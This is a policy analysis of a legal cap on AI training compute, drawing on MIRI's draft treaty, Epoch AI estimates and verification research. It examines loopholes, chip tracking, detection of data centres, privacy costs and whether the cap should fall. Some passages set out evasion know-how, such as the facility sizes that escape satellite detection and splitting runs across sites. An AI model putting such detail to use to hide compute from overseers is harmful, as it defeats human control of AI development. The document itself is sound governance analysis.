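Even if training methods stopped improving, developers could make AI systems more capable in ways that a limit on single runs would not cover. One way is to improve existing models. Estimates collected by Epoch AI suggest that a single post-training technique often improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, and that the first reasoning models made gains equivalent to about ten times more compute on some mathematics and science tests. The counting rules of Aguirre and of Scher and colleagues would restrict such upgrades, but a cap on pre-training alone would not.

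Developers can also use more computing each time a model answers, by having a reasoning model work through a problem at length or by having it try many times and choosing the best attempt. None of this adds to the training total. Aguirre's limit on the speed of running models would restrict it only at the extreme. Scher and colleagues don't restrict it, because controls on the use of models would be more invasive, but they accept that governments would need such controls once a dangerous model existed. They also acknowledge that their agreement would become less reliable if methods that depend on heavy computing during use kept improving before the agreement took effect.

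The largest gap in a cap on single runs is that it doesn't limit the number of experiments. Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have handled more than 100 capped runs a year, or about 26,000 research projects as large as the most demanding one on Barnett's list. Under a cap of 10^26 per run, a company that cancelled a larger run could still use the freed chips for research on better methods.

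Closing that gap would require a compute budget for each developer. Barnett discusses a budget of, say, 10^21 operations a month, enforced through central cloud facilities or counters built into the chips. That is far too small for a training run of 10^26 operations. A law that allowed runs of that size would need a budget of at least 10^26 operations, and a developer could use all of it on experiments instead.

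### Restricting research

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would have states prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its list of approved techniques for monitored runs would cover model design, training algorithms, data selection and generation, and ways of dividing work among chips. The list would not cover prompting or other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so developers could keep finding better ways to use the models they have.

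Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but give several reasons for them. With threefold annual progress, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks to a third of its size each year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Monitoring home computers might be impossible, and they think it would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also jump with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need so little computing that no limit on chips would catch it.

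Barnett's results strengthen their case. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, but eight would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days. Chip limits strict enough to prevent this kind of research would affect university laboratories and small firms.

For the same reason, inspectors could not enforce the research ban by watching chips. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The approved list would provide a second check, since an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

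The list would work better for some methods than for others. An inspector reading the code could probably recognise a new model design, but a better selection of training text would be much harder to spot. That is a serious weakness if data is behind much of recent progress. Interviews and whistleblowers would also become less useful as AI systems did more of the research, because fewer people would know about it.

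The ban would do harm even if it worked. A method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train usually makes a medical or educational one cheaper too. Scher and colleagues would exempt work on specific, safe applications, but concede that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. Many researchers would lose the freedom to publish, or even pursue, ordinary work in their field.

A government could also abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. They point out that the United States already restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is realistic. Someone who supports a cap of 10^26 as a modest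 precaution has much less reason to accept controls on what scientists may study.

Such a person might still adopt the approved list. A law could require developers to use only listed methods in runs close to 10^26 operations, without banning research into new ones. This would slow the improvement of the largest legal models, and at first inspectors would have few runs to check. But researchers would keep finding better methods, and developers could use them freely in smaller runs. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of about 10^25 operations with the newest methods would outperform a run at the cap that used the original list in just over two years.

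## Enforcing the cap as more actors come within reach

With 20 capable developers, all well known, a regulator could station inspectors at each one's data centres. If the number rises to 147 in five years, as in the earlier example, the regulator also has to worry about companies it has never heard of and buildings it doesn't know contain AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure monitored facilities obey the rules, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. For each task, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the threshold or facility size below which the available methods stop working. They expect the search for undeclared facilities to fail first because it depends on outward signs that fade as facilities shrink, while inspectors doing the other two tasks start with chips or factories they already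 know about.

### Keeping track of known chips

Inside a monitored facility, Koopmanschap and Barten would combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network use, and controls built into the chips. Inspectors could also re-run some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If doubts remained, the chips would be switched off. These methods work chip by chip, so they still work when a prohibited run needs fewer chips, but they cost more as more actors become able to break the rules.

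*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is less optimistic about this task. Re-running work requires a data centre that rival governments all trust, and most of the other methods need years of research. One of the more promising ideas is to restrict the flow of data between small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but send out only enough to answer users, which would make them nearly useless for a larger training run. Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence ultimately rests on switching chips off, which is reliable but would be expensive for everyone who depends on them.

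Accounting for chip use under a fixed cap also gets harder as data centres grow. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska had the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s in September 2026 and projects 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could complete a run at the cap of 10^26 operations in about 15 days now and in just over three days in 2028. Such a run would use 4 per cent of the site's yearly chip-hours now and 0.9 per cent in 2028, so to rule out a secret one, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chip-hours now and more than 99 per cent then.

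The second task, keeping track of new chips, is easier because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Under MIRI's draft agreement (Scher et al.), officials would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Governments would have to give the agreement's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and update their registers every 90 days.

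Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since governments could halt production if tracking failed. It would weaken somewhat if a prohibited run needed fewer chips, because losing a single shipment would then matter more. A small secret factory might eventually make adequate chips, but they expect it to remain easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Scher and colleagues point out that China is developing its own supply chain, so officials could not rely on TSMC alone.

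### Finding undeclared facilities

Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers may lead investigators to a hidden facility. Satellite images can then show the cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses to recognise large AI data centres.

Public information about AI chips has large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's catalogue covers sites with only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was meant to include only large sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

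The signs visible from outside a facility change with its size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

| Facility size | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Prospects for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly detectable |
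| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Nothing outside distinguishes the building |

Electricity records have the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as one of the smaller centres. Even at 10 MW, electricity use alone doesn't identify an AI facility, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power.

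The 10,000 figure relies on a single open analysis, a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every facility in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

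A search of a whole country could also do worse than the classifier's results suggest. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres may be too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases. The warning concerns sites below 100 MW, some of which could be nearly ten times the size at which the classifier succeeded. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

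Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about smaller sites, because governments, unlike outside researchers, can require owners to report their chips, demand sales records from suppliers and offer to buy equipment. Under the proposed timetable, authorities would register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years. These powers should work well against a company that ignores the law, but they offer much less assurance to a foreign government that suspects the authorities of running a secret project.

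### From a cap to a building

The lower the cap, the smaller the facilities inspectors need to find. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. Dividing the cap by that number gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 100 days, and longer runs need proportionally fewer.

| Length of run | H100s for 10^26 operations | H100s for 10^25 | H100s for 10^24 |
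|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 800 | 80 |
| 2.5 years | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |

Each H100 draws about a kilowatt, including the rest of the server and the cooling, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. A developer would therefore need about 29 MW to exceed 10^26 operations within 100 days, which is well inside the range where detection mostly works. Spreading the training over a year would reduce this to 8 MW, slightly below that range. If the cap were 10^24, a facility that exceeded it in 100 days would draw about 0.3 MW and look like any other commercial building.

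Developers have good reasons not to let a run last for years. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Epoch AI model that in its simplest form predicts that no run should last longer than 42.6 months. A developer that waits can buy better chips and may finish more operations by the same deadline. Suppose that it buys all its chips at the start with a fixed budget, and that computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g:

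- Operations completed by the deadline ∝ e^(g × start time) × (deadline − start time)

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. If price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, g is about 0.4 and the best length is 2.5 years. Growing budgets and better algorithms are further reasons to start later and run for less time.

If chip tracking prevents someone planning an illegal training run from buying new hardware, waiting won't get them better chips, so inspectors shouldn't assume that the run would be short. But a run that lasted for years would give staff more time to report it, and its methods would be out of date by the end.

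More efficient chips make a fixed cap harder to police even if nobody lowers it. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware at roughly 40 per cent a year. If that continues, the power needed for 10^26 operations will fall as follows:

| Length of run | October 2026 | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 29 MW | 5.4 MW | 1.0 MW |
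| 1 year | 8.0 MW | 1.5 MW | 0.3 MW |

The 100-day run would drop below 10 MW after a little more than three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a faster rate of about 60 per cent a year, which would shorten the time to just over two years. After ten years at the slower rate, a developer could do the run in a building with the same cooling equipment as a hotel. Some newer chips need liquid cooling, which might make a small site easier to recognise, but according to the same paper this would probably not help much against a determined government.

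Google's site in Omaha shows how quickly a real facility can change. It has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment, and Epoch AI's projection for 2028 works out at about 2,300. A data centre typically uses about 1.3 times as much power in total as its computing equipment does, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A 100-day capped run at the site would therefore use about 45 MW today and 17 MW in 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt is projected to grow faster than 40 per cent a year there, probably because the site still has some older chips.

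These gains help a hidden facility less if it cannot get the new chips. If governments tracked every chip made after the law took effect, a secret site would have to use older ones, and 29,000 H100s would still need about 29 MW in 2036. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that, with perfect tracking, governments would need to search only when an agreement began. A national law that capped training without tracking chips would not restrict secret sites to older chips.

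Delay also makes the cap harder to enforce, because more efficient chips reach unmonitored owners every year before tracking begins. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. If one organisation could gather even 100,000 of them, it could run three 100-day training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations.

### Where to enforce the cap

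Regulators can check chip factories, chip sales, cloud providers, data centres or the developers themselves. The number of actors who can reach the cap affects the work at each point differently.

| Enforcement point | What officials check | How the work grows with more capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | How many AI chips each factory makes and where they go | Hardly at all |
| Chip sales | Who buys, resells or moves chips | With the number of buyers and resales |
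| Cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing and for what | With the number of large customers, though one provider can check many |
| Data centres | Which chips are present and what they are doing | With the number of sites large enough to matter |
| Developers | Training plans, records and staff | Roughly in proportion to the number of developers |

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare advance controls such as chip licensing to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. By the same analogy, checking developers one by one is like collecting tax only by auditing every taxpayer. If the number of developers who can reach the cap rises from 20 to 147, a regulator that relies on visits and interviews needs about seven times as many staff. Officials who monitor chip factories would still have fewer than 20 factories to cover.

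That makes factories the best place to start, but an official at a factory can't know how a chip will be used after it leaves. Someone has to track the chip to its buyer and then monitor its use. Factory controls also don't cover chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that new production won't soon make these older chips unimportant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

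Tracking sales takes more work as the market broadens, because small buyers make more purchases and later resell used equipment. Under a high cap, officials could ignore small orders. If they tracked only orders of 1,000 or more H100-equivalents, they would still detect most attempts to assemble the 29,000 needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. But under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same rule would miss a buyer who needed only 290 to reach the cap in that time.

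Cloud providers may be the most useful place to check for newcomers, because a company without its own data centre has to rent computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. But each provider sees only the computing it supplies, so a regulator would need to combine records from all of them. The checks would also become less selective as computing got cheaper. If the cost of a run at the cap fell to $26 million in five years, as on the 49 per cent path, many ordinary customers might spend that much.

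Most of the extra enforcement work at data centres comes from smaller sites that become large enough to matter. Developers can also train one model across several sites, as Google did with its Gemini models, so inspectors can't clear each site on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres. If splitting the run raised its cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford the difference. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding data centres.

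Scher and colleagues also propose handling the growing number of sites by moving small clusters into larger monitored facilities. Owners could keep using their chips remotely, and large private data centres could stay where they are. If the technical body found that chips were still spread across too many places to monitor, it could require governments to concentrate them further. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

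With this kind of consolidation, 147 developers might use the same few dozen sites that 20 developers used before. Inspectors would have more customers' work to check, but they wouldn't need a team in every new company's building. Owners would have to pay to move working equipment, and governments might have to pay to build space for it. A country that adopted a cap of 10^26 on its own could require domestic owners to consolidate, but not foreign ones.

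### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

Scher and colleagues would allow no cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Chips in different rooms or buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or they work together on a task. The limit also covers total memory, to make it harder to combine many small clusters for training.

They set the limit at 16 partly because of the training thresholds. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. With the 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, they would take about five years to reach the ban. The choice also reflected cost. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so hardly any private individuals owned that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit.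 A lower limit would have affected more people and been harder to enforce, though the draft would let the technical body lower it, for example to eight.

Because the limit counts computing capacity, cheaper chips let more people buy a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents without making it more powerful. If prices followed Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, the cluster would cost about $68,000 in 2030 and $9,300 in 2035. Even at 36 per cent a year, it would cost about $23,000 in 2035, which a small firm or a school could afford.

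Fewer physical chips would also be enough to reach the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, a single chip would match 16 H100s less than six years after the H100's release. A rule meant to prevent large collections of chips would then apply to anyone with two of the newest ones.

If the limit stayed at 16 H100s, officials would have to register, inspect or relocate the equipment of a growing number of owners. Raising it to 160 would exempt most of them, but under Scher and colleagues' assumptions an unmonitored cluster could then reach 10^24 operations in about 73 days instead of two years. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit instead. If training efficiency kept tripling each year despite the draft's restrictions on research, then after three years about 0.6 of an H100 could do the training that takes 16 today.

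A law with a cap of 10^26 could set a looser limit. Because the cap is a hundred times higher, the law could allow 1,600 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites and keep the same two-year margin. That much capacity would have cost about $50 million in 2025 and would cost about $930,000 in 2035 if performance per dollar kept improving by 49 per cent a year, so small owners would be exempt for much longer. But 1,600 H100s draw only about 1.6 MW, so inspectors could not count on spotting a cluster over the limit from outside and would have to rely on sales records and reporting.

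### Home computers and privacy

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, so their conclusion that governments can track new chips doesn't extend to these cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an effective way to pool home computers for training would cause serious problems for verification. It notes that people already combine their hardware to mine cryptocurrency, but expects whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice a very large pool.

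The height of the cap strongly affects how soon home computers become a concern. Suppose a home graphics card does a tenth as much useful training work as an H100. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 cards, even if slow home internet connections caused no losses. A run of 10^24 in the same time would take about 2,900, which is closer to the number of computers in a large office building than in a city. Home computers are a distant concern for the higher cap, though faster cards and better ways to train over slow connections would make them a concern sooner.

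Monitoring powerful cards outside data centres would greatly reduce people's privacy. To rule out a small contribution to a training run, a government would need to know who owned each card and something about what it was doing. The machine containing the card may also hold private messages, medical records or a journalist's files. Checks at data centres raise a milder version of this problem. Scher and colleagues would let officials examine the training data of monitored runs, including health and banking information, but would log their access and forbid copying.

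Monitoring methods differ in how much they reveal. A camera in a server room shows whether someone has moved a chip, while re-running a program can expose the user's data and code. Current chips have security features that could report the chips' location after a software update. But an owner who wanted to hide chips could decline the update, and Scher and colleagues don't expect the feature to withstand a capable government.

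*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the danger from advanced AI will probably outweigh the costs of monitoring in most cases. Scher helped write that paper and MIRI's later draft, which opposes monitoring home computers but still asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. As consumer cards get faster, that rule could cover ordinary buyers well before they own enough hardware to exceed the 16-chip limit. A cap of 10^26 makes it easier to leave these buyers unmonitored, because a regulator could ignore sales of a few dozen H100-equivalents and still notice someone buying thousands.

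## Deciding whether the cap should fall

A cap that stays at 10^26 operations holds constant only the size of the largest legal training run. Each year that run gets cheaper, needs less electricity and produces a better model. Legislators would have to raise the cap to hold the run's cost or electricity use constant, and lower it to hold the model's capability constant.

### What the cap should hold constant

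The table shows where the cap would be after five years under each aim. It uses the same annual rates as before: price-performance rises by 49 per cent (Epoch AI's central estimate), energy efficiency rises by 40 per cent, and training methods become three times as efficient. The last column gives the size of run that would produce an equally capable model with October 2026 methods.

| What stays constant | Yearly change in the cap | Cap after 5 years | Cost of a capped run then | Equivalent run with 2026 methods |
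|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | None | 10^26 | $26 million | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Cost of a capped run | Up 49% | 7.3 × 10^26 | $192 million | 1.8 × 10^29 |
| Power for a 100-day run | Up 40% | 5.4 × 10^26 | $141 million | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Capability of a capped model | Divided by 3 | 4.1 × 10^23 | $108,000 | 10^26 |

If the cost of reaching the cap were held at $192 million and budgets didn't grow, the 20 organisations in the earlier example would still be the only ones able to reach it in 2031. But each could legally train a model that would take 1.8 × 10^29 operations with today's methods, which makes little sense in a law intended to keep AI systems controllable. An inspector might prefer to hold the power constant, since an illegal 100-day run would still draw about 29 MW and be fairly easy to find. However, capped models would improve almost as fast as they would if the cost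 were held constant.

To hold capability constant, legislators would have to divide the cap by three each year, lowering it to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and about 4 × 10^23 after five. If methods improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores, the cap would have to fall to 1.3 × 10^22 within five years. The rate of improvement is too uncertain to write either schedule into law with confidence.

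Cheaper hardware doesn't affect that calculation, because it doesn't make any single capped run more dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction. They think that the threshold "must be set lower over time" because better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for dangerous capabilities, and that cheaper hardware and better training over slow connections make any given threshold harder to maintain.

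People who agree on limiting AI capability may still disagree about where to set the limit. MIRI contrasts its own aim of preventing superintelligence with the stricter aim of allowing no model to surpass those that existed before the agreement, perhaps because even small improvements could put many people out of work. The stricter aim requires lowering the cap every time methods improve. Preventing superintelligence leaves room for some improvement, as long as a margin remains between the best legal model and a dangerous one.

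### The case for lowering it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known call for a falling cap in TIME magazine in March 2023. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces the central passage. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide ceiling on training compute, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wanted to "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He didn't cite the falling price of chips as a reason for lowering it.

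Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify a low starting point. They chose 10^24 partly as "a buffer against algorithmic progress". If somebody could say how many operations a dangerous model would take with today's methods, it would be easy to work out how long such a buffer lasts:

- Years of protection = ln(dangerous run ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose the danger begins at 10^28 operations. With threefold annual progress, a fixed cap of 10^26 would keep capped models below that level for 4.2 years, and with sixfold progress for 2.6 years. A cap of 10^24 would double both figures. A low starting cap can therefore replace some later cuts. It prohibits a larger number of useful models from the first day, but it avoids the need to win political support for a cut every year as the margin shrinks.

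Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would evaluate models from the monitored training runs to track how far methods were improving despite the ban on research. The treaty's technical body could then adjust the thresholds based on the results, instead of following a timetable of cuts. A regulator with a cap of 10^26 could similarly test each year's best models trained with just under that much compute, although tests can miss an ability or reveal it too late.

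In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) would rather lower the cap too early than too late, because officials can later raise a cap they set too low but may never be able to withdraw a dangerous model. If a dangerous model becomes trainable below the cap, he writes, the cap "must be lowered", but by then somebody may have trained one. Its owner could not prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Ordinary training already spreads copies over many chips, and the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few.

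Barnett adds that no one would recognise the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act conservatively. MIRI makes the same argument by comparing the situation to driving in fog, where a driver who knows there is a cliff ahead brakes. This is a good argument for leaving a margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be or how fast the cap should fall. On its own, it would justify any cut, including a ban on all training, so someone still has to weigh the value of the models that each cut would prevent.

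### The risk from more actors

Falling prices supply a separate argument, which would apply even if algorithms stood still. Heim and Pilz expect the spread of dangerous capabilities to increase the chance of misuse and accidents, simply because more people can train the models. They don't attach a probability to each actor, so the figure here is invented. Suppose that each organisation able to reach the cap has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster with a capped model:

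- Chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^(number of actors)

With 20 actors, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 2 per cent. With 147, the number reached after five years in the earlier example, it is about 14 per cent. If the number of actors grows steadily from 20 to 147, the chance of at least one disaster over the five years is about 32 per cent, compared with just under 10 per cent if it stays at 20.

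The formula assumes that the actors' risks are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Developers copy one another's methods, train on similar data and may share an undiscovered flaw. If either all of them failed or none did, the chance of a disaster would be 0.1 per cent however many there were. If half of each actor's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance with 147 actors would be about 7 per cent. For a given average risk per actor, the chance can't exceed the number of actors multiplied by that average, here 14.7 per cent, so the independent case is close to the worst. Shared flaws make a disaster less likely in any one year, but they could cause many actors to fail at once.

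The assumption that every organisation carries the same risk is even weaker. If the original 20 each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and the 127 newcomers 0.3 per cent, because they have smaller safety teams or worse intentions, the yearly chance rises to 33 per cent. If the newcomers are mostly careful firms with a risk of 0.01 per cent, it is only 3 per cent. And many organisations that can afford the run won't do it. With the 12 left after the barriers in the earlier example, each at 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 1.2 per cent. Who the newcomers are matters more than exactly how many there are, and we can't learn who they are by counting budgets.

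This argument also has a problem as support for a cap that holds capability constant. Under that cap, a capped run costs $108,000 after five years, and far more than 147 organisations could pay for it. Even with the flattest distribution of budgets considered earlier, the number would rise from 20 to about 845. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 57 per cent. To bring that back to 2 per cent, each capped run would have to be about 42 times safer than in 2026.

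So if a capped model is slightly dangerous in anyone's hands, keeping its capability constant isn't enough, and the cap has to fall faster than algorithms improve. The number of people training capped models hardly matters if those models are practically harmless. The calculation is a reason to set the cap low enough that a government could accept thousands of people training models at the cap.

Lowering the cap also works only on people who obey it. Someone who intends to break the law can afford the same dangerous training run whatever the cap is. A lower cap would prevent a careless company from legally training a dangerous model, but stopping a determined offender depends on enforcement.

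### What a falling cap would cost

A cap of 10^26 operations affects very few known models. A cap of 4 × 10^23 would affect many more, since Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by mid-2025. In theory, developers with the best methods would lose nothing under the lower cap, because they could build the same model with fewer operations. A university or small firm a year behind would need three times as many operations as the law allowed just to match the model that was legal the year before.

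Methods also improve at different rates in different fields. If methods for modelling proteins improved by half each year while the cap fell at the rate suited to language models, protein researchers would lose half of their effective computing each year. Some of the most useful AI work could end up under the tightest limits without having become any more dangerous. After about eight and a half years, the cap would reach 10^22. MIRI set its monitoring threshold there partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident, but by then training above it would be illegal.

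Companies would also find it harder to plan. A developer who spent $208 million on 8,000 H100s could complete one capped run in a year under the original law. After the first cut, the same chips would finish the largest legal run in four months, and after five years, they would finish it in a day and a half. No single run would need a cluster that large anymore. The chips would keep some of their value, because the owner could still use them to serve customers or do many smaller runs. Announcing a cut would also give developers a reason to rush their largest runs before it took effect.

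Barnett expects investments that assume continued progress, such as today's data-centre construction, to make restraint politically harder. If that's right, a government that intends to lower the cap at some point has a reason to do it before many companies have planned around 10^26. Companies have less reason to complain about cuts they knew about before buying their chips.

Enforcement would suffer most from a falling cap. If the cap fell in step with better algorithms while chips became more efficient, the power needed for a 100-day run at the cap would fall by a factor of 4.2 each year. It would drop below 10 MW, where open satellite searches begin to fail, after about nine months, compared with a little over three years under a fixed cap. In just under four years it would drop below 0.1 MW, where nothing on the outside distinguishes the building from others. With H100s, 10 MW supports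 about 3.4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, so the cap could fall to roughly a third of its original level before inspectors had to rely mainly on chip records and informants.

By the fifth year, money would hardly be a barrier either. The cap would be 243 times lower and each operation 7.3 times cheaper, so the computing for a training run at the cap would cost about $108,000 instead of $192 million. Across Epoch AI's range for annual improvement in price-performance, 36 to 66 per cent, the cost would be between $170,000 and $63,000. If algorithmic progress were sixfold a year and prices followed the central trend, it would be about $3,400. These sums leave out staff and data, and a newcomer would need somebody who knew the latest methods, but an official would still have to worry about anyone with roughly $100,000.

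Supporters of a falling cap can fairly reply that the law doesn't cause this. By 2031, a model as capable as today's capped model would cost $108,000 to train wherever the cap stood, and a fixed cap would simply make the run legal. A ban that catches some offenders may be better than allowing such runs. But an unenforceable ban would also do harm. Honest developers would stop while dishonest ones carried on, and each government in a treaty would suspect the others of violations that none of them could rule out.

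Those suspicions could be dangerous. Yudkowsky wants governments to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike if necessary, even at the risk of a wider war. One commenter on the forum post, who put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 20 per cent, called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. As the cap fell, more buildings could cause such disputes, and the evidence about each one would be weaker.

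Finally, lowering the cap wouldn't close the gaps described earlier, such as the use of more compute when a model answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several of these gaps and cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Her criticism also applies to a cap that falls by a fixed fraction each year, because its schedule depends on a guess about that relationship.

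### Keeping the number and enforcing it harder

Legislators could leave the cap at 10^26 and spend more on finding violations. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled how long this might work between two rival powers that agree to stop improving their AI systems while their computing capacity keeps growing. In one example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the lagging country cheats from the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, because it can no longer learn from the leader's progress. If it starts cheating after both have complied for a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The longer the agreement lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

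Gan then works out how much of a monitoring burden each country would accept. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 units to each country, an open race is worth 1, and undetected cheating is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race and gets 1. If the chance of being caught is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32 per cent. Inspectors can therefore make cheating unattractive without being nearly certain to catch it. But as the available time shrinks, they have to search harder to keep the same chance of catching it, and neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding the race.

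Under Gan's assumptions, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both sides make a verified commitment to do the same safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting.

The dates mean little because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says some of them aren't based on evidence. He also models a freeze on capability research, which is stricter than a cap that lets methods improve. A government worried about losing an advantage may accept a 32 per cent chance of detection, but one that fears extinction is unlikely to, because a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. As long as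 computing capacity grows, a fixed limit needs more enforcement each year, so an enforcement budget that is adequate at the start will later fall short.

### Slowing the trends instead

Governments could limit chip production, which would directly slow the growth in Gan's model. Koopmanschap and Barten found production caps in two of the eight proposals they compared. Such a limit would also affect hospitals, scientists and ordinary users, who rely on the same chips. And it would address improving price-performance, the smaller of the two trends. If price-performance stopped improving but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, training up to a cap that held capability constant would still cost only about $790,000 after five years.

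Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips as well as the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to respond. They decided against it so that existing AI models could stay in use and the agreement would be easier to accept.

Limits on research would do more to avoid a falling cap. Suppose a ban slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall only to 1.3 × 10^25 in five years, and a capped run would then cost about $3.4 million. If the ban stopped progress entirely, the cap could stay at 10^26. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months needs some such restrictions. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban would slow the cap's fall, and it would restrict scientific freedom, as described earlier. A legislator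 has to choose between limiting research and tightening the cap on everyone's training runs each year.

### Exemptions and defences

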